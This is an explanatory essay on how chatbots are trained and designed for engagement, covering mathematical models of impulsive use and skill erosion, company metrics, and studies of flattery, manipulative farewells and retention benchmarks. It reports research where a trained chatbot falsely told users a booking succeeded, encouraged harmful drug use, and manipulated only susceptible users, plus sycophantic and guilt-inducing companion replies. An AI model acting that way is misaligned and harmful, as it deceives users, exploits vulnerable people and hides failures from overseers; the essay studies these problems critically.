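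Each user in the model has two sets of preferences. Her impulsive side reacts only to the item in front of her, such as a post or a video. Her patient side looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what she really wants. A session runs like this:

1. Her patient side decides whether to open the app, based on how worthwhile a visit usually is.
2. She consumes an item. With probability $p$ it appeals to her impulsive side, and she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
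3. Otherwise her patient side decides. It stays while she is still getting something from the items and leaves once she has had enough. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more.

While she wants more, an item is worth $v$ to her on average. Afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. On average she wants $1/(1-q)$ items, and impulse then carries her through another $p/(1-p)$. Her expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

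$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as $S$ isn't negative. If it is, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. She wants five items on average and gains 2 from each, so a visit without any impulsive use is worth 10. The company then tries versions with a stronger pull:

| Chance that an item appeals to impulse ($p$) | Average items per visit ($T$) | Net benefit to the user ($S$) |
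|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

The company can see the middle column but not the one on the right, so each change looks like an improvement until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only this pull, the version with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. In the example, that happens at an average of 15 items.

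The company could also have reached 14 items by making a better product. If $p$ stays at zero and $q$ rises to about 0.93, she has a use for all 14 items and her benefit is 28. Session length alone can't distinguish this product from the one that leaves her with a benefit of 1. The rise in messages that OpenAI reported among people in their first six months on ChatGPT is ambiguous in the same way.

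Engagement can also rise while benefit falls without any impulsive use, if items hold the user's interest for longer but are each worth less. This happens when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos because nobody made a short one. Cutting $v$ from 3 to 1.5 and raising $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 then doubles the session to ten items and halves the benefit to 5. This may be the more important case for chatbots. A video feed can keep people watching automatically, whereas someone using a chatbot normally has to type the next message, which gives her patient side a chance to stop. But she will still send ten messages if it takes ten to get her answer.

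If no item has much impulsive pull and all are about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users close to the greatest benefit they could get, so the model isn't an argument against measuring engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill, unlike crisps. To find out which kind of content it offers, a company could ask users how long they had meant to stay, or suggest a break and see how many leave. It could also check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer.

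There are no estimates of $p$ or $q$ for ChatGPT here. The model also assumes that users never change, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work. The model therefore explains how a company can mistake use for benefit, but not how use might make a person need the product more.

### Training chatbots to keep people talking

Some companies have openly sought engagement. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In 2023 its researchers argued that the critical thing to optimise in such chatbots was how engaging and entertaining they were. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how they optimised for this using GPT-J, a language model that was small even by the standards of the time.

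The researchers labelled replies automatically from users' behaviour instead of paying people to judge them. A reply counted as good if, for example, the user kept talking or didn't ask the chatbot to try again. They trained a reward model to predict these labels. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote several possible replies, usually four, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted score.

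Irvine and colleagues measured the effect with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare the results. They report that the method made conversations up to 70% longer, although the largest gain in their main results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different underlying chatbot. They also measured retention, the share of users still active after a given time, in groups of at least 10,000 new users. After thirty days, the best version had increased retention by 30.3% in relative terms, which would have raised a rate of 10% to about 13%.

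| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that kept people talking were evidently not quite the same ones that brought them back. Retention may track satisfaction more closely than conversation length does, because a person who regrets a long evening with a chatbot can decide not to return. But people also come back to things they are attached to, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone was better off. Training the reward model to predict star ratings lengthened conversations less than training it to predict whether the user would keep talking. Users gave four stars, the top mark, to 84% of the messages they rated, and training the model to predict four-star ratings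 lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Training it to predict ratings of at least two stars or at least three lengthened them by 8.7% and 9.8% respectively, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones.

Meta has since used a more elaborate process for the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) states the goal as improving the breadth and depth of user engagement. Trained annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and these rankings supplied the main reward. The team also predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to select training examples. In week-long A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new models raised engagement, by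 up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

That shows a large company has trained chatbots for engagement, but not whether users were worse off as a result. The characters' instruction violations also fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so people may have talked more because the characters behaved as requested. A one-week test is too short to show whether anyone became dependent. Nie and colleagues contrast their social characters with assistants built to be knowledgeable and helpful, so their work is weak evidence about how companies train assistants.

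### When ratings reward the wrong thing

Instead of measuring engagement, a company could ask people whether they liked an answer. Meta tried something close to this with its general assistant, Meta AI, where users can respond to a message with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to predict these hearts and using its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety than a version trained without that reward.

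When the researchers optimised too strongly for this reward, the assistant began repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often end a conversation warmly with a heart, so saying goodbye was a good way to earn one. Since a goodbye is unlikely to prolong a conversation, this shows that training on ratings can distort a chatbot's behaviour even without any attempt to keep people talking.

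The distortions can be much worse than a needless goodbye. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error, and after training it often told them that the booking had gone through. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well for supporting it, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

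Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users in the drug-use conversations susceptible in this way. The trained model still gave harmful encouragement to those users while treating the others properly. It identified them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. A company looking at average behaviour could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy often did. Extra safety training and data filtering only partly fixed the problem, and sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

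The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward such answers, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. Studies of real use are needed to find out whether people give high ratings to conversations that disempower them. The experiment does show that a few exploitable users can be enough for a model to learn this behavior, even if nobody sets an engagement target.

OpenAI had a milder form of the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

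OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. None of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. The checks it did run mostly looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

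By this account, ratings distorted the training, and users' approval then helped the resulting model pass the final check. Engagement also counted in that check, according to the Times investigation. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to this version, which staff called HH. So return visits seem to have helped HH beat other versions, even if OpenAI never trained it to bring people back. The version OpenAI restored afterwards had problems too, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

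### What the companies aim for

The best public evidence about targets at a general-assistant company concerns OpenAI. Much of it comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who spoke to more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told them that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Some colleagues objected because OpenAI had until then cared mainly about impressive research. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

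In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed its goal of reaching a billion users by early 2026, according to US media reports cited in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI has pledged not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. These goals don't strictly contradict that pledge, because someone who opens the app for a minute counts as much as someone who stays for five hours.

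OpenAI changed its main measure in December 2026. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo, first reported by Bloomberg, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put near-term revenue first. He called weekly users one of the "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". Kleinberg and colleagues had a similar worry about use as a proxy for welfare rather than income. OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users, according to a person familiar with the matter.

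Only about one in twelve of those users pays for a subscription. OpenAI can earn money from the others through advertising, a business it says is growing fast. Its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter of 2026. But its total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below target, so it is under strong pressure to earn more from each kind of customer.

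The evidence does not establish that anyone at OpenAI chose flattery to make people return. OpenAI tracked return visits, set a target for daily users and released a flattering model that had done well with users, despite its own testers' doubts. Gretchen Krueger, who once worked on policy research there, said some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But the company had already listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, and it withdrew the update within days. Negligence explains the episode at least as well as a deliberate choice does. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

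The effect of advertising is also an inference for now. A company that sells advertising can usually show more of it to people who spend longer with the product, which is a reason to expect pressure to increase engagement. But this incentive doesn't show that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to make people see more adverts.

### What empty engagement costs a company

Subscriptions create a different incentive. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same whether she gets her answer in two messages or twenty, but twenty cost more to produce. Brockman wrote in his memo that more efficient computing would leave more capacity for earning revenue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese report on the memo. By that logic, pointless conversation with a subscriber wastes computing power that could earn revenue.

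This protects subscribers from padding better than from dependence. The company profits most from a subscriber who uses the product lightly and never cancels. Someone who can no longer write a letter without it, or who would be distraught to lose an AI companion, is very unlikely to cancel. A subscription business can therefore profit from dependence even while it loses money on idle chat.

Business customers are less likely to be satisfied by use that accomplishes little, because an employer pays for finished work and can check whether the software saves time. As Constantin notes, Anthropic, which relies more heavily on business customers than OpenAI does, overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so a company can grow without the largest consumer audience. But the employer's interests aren't the same as the employee's. If a programmer finishes her work faster but gradually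 forgets how to trace a fault, her employer may see only the faster work. Some businesses also pay according to how much text a model processes, so a wordier model can bring in more money.

Users can also leave. In the numerical example above, the company could stretch an average visit to 15 items before the user gave up on the app. If a rival product doubles the value of her alternatives, raising $W$ from 1 to 2, she gives up once the average visit passes 7.5 items. The general limit is $v/(W(1-q))$, so when users have better alternatives, a company can add less empty engagement before they leave.

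Dependence can weaken this protection by making the alternatives worse. If she has drifted away from her friends, or lost the skill she would otherwise use, $W$ may fall to 0.5, and the company can then hold her for 30 items a visit. The people with the most reason to leave may therefore be the easiest for a company to keep. This effect of dependence goes beyond what Kleinberg and colleagues claim, because the users in their model don't change, but it follows directly from the formula.

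The threat of losing customers has given OpenAI reason both to remove a sycophantic model and to make a less sycophantic one warmer. Users complained about the flattering GPT-4o at once, which helped to get it removed within a weekend. A few months later, in August 2025, the company released GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusions. Some users said that it was cold and that they had lost a friend, and Turley wrote in his Code Orange message that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI then let people choose a friendlier personality.

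The risk of losing users also restrains a company only if users notice the harm soon enough for the company to care. Brockman told staff that most projects should aim for results within about six months, because two years is "an eternity in AI". A tenant who is slowly forgetting how to write her own letters may take two years to notice.

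## Product features that prolong use

A chatbot's user sees features such as a compliment on her letter, a question at the end of each answer, or a message on her phone, but not the company's targets or how it trained the model. Research on such a feature can show that products have it, that it raises use, or that it harms the user. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a feature can have either effect without the other.

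| Feature | Do products have it? | Does it raise use? | Does it harm users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and validation | Yes | Probably: people say they would come back more | Yes, in short experiments on how people judge their own conduct |
| Replies that discourage leaving | Yes, in most companion apps tested | Yes, by a minute or so | They annoy people, but lasting harm is unclear |
| Unprompted messages | Yes | Plausible | Unclear |
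| Memory | Yes | Plausible | Unclear |
| Human-like persona | Yes | Mixed evidence | Unclear from the persona alone |
| Closing offers | Yes, very often in tests | Plausible, and some users say so | A few users say so |

### Flattery and validation

Approval is pleasant, so a person who gets it from a chatbot may go back for more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined approval of users' actions, which is broader than agreement with false statements. Across 11 models, chatbots gave this approval 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. In 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

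Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and others in that group, so the percentages are out of date. The team's experiments on 2,405 people in the United States matter more, because they tested how approval affects the person who receives it. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that did one or the other.

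After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

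Participants nevertheless preferred the approving chatbot. They trusted it 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement, so labelling replies as AI-generated would be a poor remedy.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people humbler and less keen to return. The return figure is also based on what people said they intended straight after one conversation. The imagined disputes are clearer evidence of harm, because participants took the part of someone the forum had already judged to be in the wrong. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants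 who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

### Replies that discourage leaving

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, which gives the app a chance to reply before they go. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12–23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

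They then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. These goodbyes were simulated, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was an attempt to keep the user in the conversation, for instance by inducing guilt or ignoring the goodbye. Such attempts made up 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. There were none from the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish.

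Chai's place in that list is surprising because its developer had openly trained chatbots to keep people talking. A model playing a jealous lover will probably object when the user leaves, so clingy goodbyes may be due as much to an app's characters as to its engagement targets, and the audit can't separate these two causes.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply from an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

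| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says she isn't going | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Protests that she hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
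| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary farewell did. The paper's main figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, which amounted to 82 seconds.

The promise of "one more thing" made people curious, and almost all of them asked what it was. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, which is consistent with a quick retort. Some of the angriest responses were to the chatbot that grabbed the user's arm ("Are you threatening me?"). In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to talk to the arm-grabbing chatbot again after eight that evening.

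Needy and threatening replies made people want to quit, so a company that tracks cancellations has a reason to drop them. It has much less reason to drop the reply that promises one more thing. That reply kept people longest, and they were no more inclined to quit than after a neutral farewell, even though they rated it as more manipulative. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on an established bond.

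Eighty-two seconds is a small loss, and the experiments didn't measure whether people came back the next day. But they show that a single sentence can get people to stay longer after they have decided to leave. Each delay is a minor failure of autonomy, but the delays could add up for someone who says goodbye to an AI companion every night.

### Unprompted messages and notifications

A companion might message a user to ask how her interview went, which could increase use just by reminding her of the app. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message people first. Meta said the chatbots would do this only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages.

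*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design code for chatbots, written with help from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff at AI companies. Under the code, developers should not send surprise messages unless an adult has asked for them, or rely on excessive notifications to bring people back. The paper's tests score a model's replies, so they can't show how often products break these rules. A company could easily measure how notifications affect use by switching them off for a random group of users.

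The rule about asking first is sensible because the same notification can serve either the user or the company. A woman who tells her assistant to remind her to take her tablets at eight is using it to carry out her own plan. If the company picks the time and subject, the message may serve only the company.

### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot with memory can recall that its user has a sister in Leeds or dislikes long answers. Such details improve its answers, which gives the user a good reason to use it more. They also make it harder to switch to a rival, which would not have them.

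A chatbot's memory may also make people feel known. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* advises designers that remembered details and shared history can deepen a teenager's bond with a companion. It recommends letting users decide what the chatbot remembers, and warns against using memory to make the bond feel exclusive. This is design advice, not a measurement of how much longer people stay because of memory.

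Removing memory would make an AI product easier to leave, but users would lose a lot. Someone with a chronic illness, for example, would have to explain her history again in every conversation. Letting her take the stored information to a rival product would keep the benefit of memory and remove much of the lock-in.

### A human-like persona

Companion apps give chatbots names, faces and backstories, and a general assistant may also talk as if it had feelings. People may then treat leaving as rude, as some of Jessie's polite users seemed to.

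*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations from people who had become caught up in delusions while using chatbots. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Romance may have prolonged these conversations, but people who were already absorbed were also more likely to express romantic interest, and we can't tell from the records which came first. These users were also not typical, since some exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

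Experiments give less reason to think that a persona alone brings people back. Cheng and colleagues gave some replies a warm, human-like style and others a neutral, machine-like one, and the style had no significant effect on whether people wanted to return. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Four weeks later, 14 people said they had kept using the chatbot after the study, and 40 said they had kept playing the games. Six were still using the chatbot, and 26 were still playing. Word games are a demanding comparison because many people play them daily for years, but the result shows that three weeks with a companion needn't create a habit. A later trial varied how actively a chatbot seeks a relationship, which neither of these experiments did.

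Warmth also has uses unrelated to retention. A person ashamed of her debts may find it easier to describe them to an AI that sounds kind.

### Closing offers and retention benchmarks

Chatbots often end an answer by offering to do something else, such as turning the answer into a table. Accepting takes one word, so the offer could easily lengthen a conversation. The offer can also be useful. The tenant with the deposit letter, for example, might not have known that a chatbot could check her lease.

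Researchers have built benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, to measure how often models do this and similar things. An early one, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulative design. Its "user retention" category mostly covers chatbots' attempts to foster a sense of friendship with the user. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to nearly 40 models in Chinese and English. User retention was by far the most common problem, appearing in 75% of the English tests. Rates ranged from 36% for GPT-4o to 96% for one version of the Chinese model Qwen3. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

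EUDAIMONIA tests 26 models, including some from September 2026, for nine behaviours that its design code forbids. Huang and colleagues checked the models' replies to real ChatGPT users' messages and to rewritten versions of them. One forbidden behaviour is the "engagement hook", any tactic that extends the conversation or encourages a return visit beyond what the user asked for. The other eight include flattery and claiming human experiences.

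| Model | Share of all checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 (September 2026) | 13.8% |

Grok-4.7 also had the lowest rate of engagement hooks, and the worst model's rate was more than 50 percentage points higher. xAI, which makes Grok, went from worst to best in 19 months, so a company can evidently train much of this behaviour out. The rates don't describe ordinary conversations, because the researchers selected messages that had provoked bad replies from older models.

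Hooks are also hard for AI judges to score. Two people judging the same reply agreed 95% of the time about whether it contained a hook, but GPT-5.4, one of the AI judges, agreed with people only 57.5% of the time. Slightly rewording a user's message, without changing its meaning, changed the main judge's verdict in 14 of 36 comparisons. Small differences between models' hook scores are therefore weak evidence that the models behave differently.

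The results in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* look far worse. Ten models held long conversations with simulated users, and in the emotional ones they avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time. The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to, because EUDAIMONIA's main test scores one reply, while a model fails ImpactBench's test if it solicits engagement anywhere in a conversation. ImpactBench's simulated users also had hidden goals designed to draw out bad behaviour, and MIT Media Lab warns that its scores don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

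Benchmarks can show that models make these offers, but not whether the offers keep people talking. Testing this would take an experiment like the one with Jessie, in which some people get the closing offer and others don't.

### People with few alternatives

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 adults in the United States who use chatbots for emotional support about how these features feel. Some also took part in a four-week diary, focus groups and final interviews. All used general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, and most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones.

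Many users had few other options. One had stopped going to therapy because of the cost, and another couldn't afford even the reduced rate an online therapy company had offered. Others had friends but didn't want to wear them out with complaints. They valued the chatbot because it was cheap, answered immediately, helped them put feelings into words and didn't judge them. One said it made life feel much less lonely.

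Participants also disliked much of the chatbot's behavior. Several called it a "yes-man", and many had written standing instructions against flattery, which they had to keep reinforcing. One participant complained that every chat ended with a series of questions. Another ordered the chatbot to stop asking them, and it sent a final message saying it wouldn't bother her. A third said its constant questions had made her "spiral worse", until a conversation with a human therapist resolved the issue. But one participant who had learned about manipulative goodbyes began to lose interest in the apps that use them, so knowing about a tactic can sometimes weaken its effect.

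Vecchione and colleagues conclude that companies optimise these systems for engagement at the expense of people who need care. Their interviews are good evidence of how the features feel to these users, but can't establish why a company built the features or how they affect people in general. All 18 participants were already using chatbots for support when they joined, and the study had no comparison group. A man who spends hours a day with a chatbot may do so because of its design, because he has nobody else to talk to, or both.

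Participants' accounts help separate what people value in a chatbot from what merely keeps them using it. A chatbot that stopped asking questions when told to would be just as cheap and just as available at three in the morning. Validation is harder to remove without losing something people value, because someone who wants to be heard without judgement may take any disagreement as judgement. Still, several participants wanted disagreement, and one wished her chatbot would fight with her a little more.

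## How reliance and skill change each other: a mathematical model

A chatbot with no flattery, notifications or closing offers could still make someone dependent on it by being better than they are at something they would otherwise practise. McCord's ratchet works this way, but a verbal argument can't show whether the process must run to the end or can stop or reverse. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) expresses the idea in two equations, in which the outcome depends on where the person starts.

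### The two equations

The model follows one person who faces many similar tasks, such as short programming exercises, and either does each one alone or hands it to an AI system. It uses five quantities:

- $\theta$ (theta) is his skill when he works alone, from 0 to 1, where 1 means faultless work.
- $p$ is the share of tasks he delegates.
- $a$ is the AI's skill on the same scale (the paper writes it as $\theta_a$).
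- $\Delta$ (delta) is how strongly his skill decays when he doesn't use it.
- $\kappa$ (kappa) is how quickly he adjusts his delegation.

Skill and delegation then change at these rates:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-a)^2\big]$$

The left side of each equation is a rate of change over time. The unit of time could be a week or a month, because nobody has matched it to real time.

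In the first equation, $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ is learning. He learns only from the tasks he does himself, and he learns more from them when he has more skill left to gain. The term $\Delta p\,\theta$ is forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks he delegates and the skill he has to lose. The factor $\theta(1-\theta)$ keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either limit.

The second equation compares his error, $(1-\theta)^2$, with the AI's, $(1-a)^2$. He delegates more when his error is larger and less when it is smaller. The factor $p(1-p)$ keeps the share he delegates between 0 and 1.

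Suppose first that a teacher fixes the share of tasks he may delegate, so that only the first equation applies. His skill stops changing when learning balances forgetting, which happens at

$$\theta = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

With $\Delta = 2$, a person who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, whether he started as a near-beginner or an expert. If he delegated more, he would end up with less skill, but he would regain it by delegating less again.

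When he chooses the share to delegate himself by comparing results, there are two stable outcomes. In one he has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other he has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a saddle point, at $\theta = a$ and $p = (1-a)/(1-a+\Delta a)$, where neither his skill nor the share changes. Even a slight change in either one is usually enough to move him toward one of the two stable outcomes.

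Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single boundary through this point divides all the possible starting positions. People who start above it, with more delegation, end up with low skill, while people who start below it end up with high skill. The boundary slopes upwards, so a beginner can safely delegate less than an expert can. This is an example of path dependence, in which a system's end state depends on where it started or what happened to it along the way.

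### Two trainees with the same skill

If an AI system has a skill of $a = 0.5$, with $\kappa = 3$ and $\Delta = 2$, the saddle point is at $\theta = 0.5$ and $p = 1/3$. Two trainee programmers, Ana and Ben, both start with a skill of 0.4. Ana delegates 20% of her tasks and Ben 30% of his.

Ben's skill at first rises at a rate of $0.4 \times 0.6 \times [0.7 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4]$, which is about 0.043. His delegation rises faster, at $3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times [0.36 - 0.25]$, or about 0.069. Repeating this calculation in small steps gives the paths below. The last column shows a trainee who starts with the same skill but never uses AI.

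| Time | Ana's skill | Ana delegates | Ben's skill | Ben delegates | Skill without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.43 | 41% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 22% | 0.39 | 55% | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 11% | 0.23 | 90% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.11 | over 99% | 0.89 |

Both trainees delegate more at first because the AI is better than either of them. Ana's skill reaches 0.5 at about time 2, and from then on she does better work alone, so she delegates less. Ben's skill peaks at 0.43 just before time 2. He never catches up with the AI, so he never sees a reason to delegate less. At a skill of 0.4, the boundary between these two outcomes is delegating about 24% of tasks, and the two trainees started on opposite sides of it.

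If Ben had stuck to his initial habit of 30%, his skill would have risen to 0.54. He lost his skill because he kept adjusting his habit to whatever gave the best result that day, as a sensible person would if he looked no further ahead.

Ana also falls behind the trainee who never used AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this happens to everyone who starts out less skilled than the AI. Delegation improves their work at first, but after some point their work, including the parts the AI did, is permanently worse than it would have been without AI. Ana's gap shrinks toward zero over time, while Ben's appears before time 0.3 and never closes.

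### What better AI does to the boundary

If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the boundary for a person with a skill of 0.4 drops from delegating about 24% of tasks to about 11%. Ana now starts above the boundary, so her skill climbs to about 0.47 and then falls like Ben's. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, better AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to low skill. For anyone who delegates at all, however skilled, some level of AI skill below 1 would be enough to lead them to low skill.

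If Ana wrongly believes that the AI system's skill is 0.6, she will delegate as much as if it were, and her skill will follow the same path. In this model, overrating AI is therefore as dangerous to her skill as a real improvement in AI, without the better work that a real improvement would produce.

How quickly people change their habits also matters. A novice who is less skilled than the AI is safer if he changes slowly, because he has time to improve before he hands over too much. But an expert who is more skilled than the AI and has got into the habit of delegating is safer if he changes quickly, because he will soon notice that he does better alone.

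### Getting the skill back

Suppose Ben loses access to the AI at time 10, so $p$ is zero. Under the first equation, his skill climbs back to 0.4 in about 2.2 units of time, much less than it took to fall to 0.11. Ben can relearn, but he stays stuck while he has the AI because it is better than he is. Relearning takes longer if his skill has fallen further, because the factor $\theta$ slows progress when skill is near zero.

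Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much bleaker conclusion from a similar pair of equations. They describe the loss of skill as nearly irreversible even if the AI disappears, and estimate that recovery takes $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, where $\alpha$ is the speed of learning and $\varepsilon$ is a small capacity to learn from nothing. With $\varepsilon$ set at 0.01, that is $100/\alpha$. But learning in their equation speeds up as skill returns. If the person delegates nothing, the equation gives a time of about $4.6/\alpha$ to go from zero to half of full skill, about a twentieth of their estimate. This could still be a long time if $\alpha$ is small.

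AI rarely disappears, so it is more useful to ask whether people would go back to working without it while it was still available. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies this in a population of people who copy their more successful peers. Work with AI is worth $b$ to everyone who uses it, while a fully skilled person's unaided work is worth 1. Skill grows with practice and erodes with AI use, each at its own rate.

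A population of experts takes up AI only if $b$ is above 1. But once everyone has adopted it and lost their skill, $b$ has to fall to about 0.32 in Lambiotte's main example before the population goes back. Someone who gives up AI alone starts with almost no skill and produces poor work for a while, so she may return to AI before she is good enough for anyone to copy her. When $b$ is between 0.32 and 1, the population stays in whichever state it is already in.

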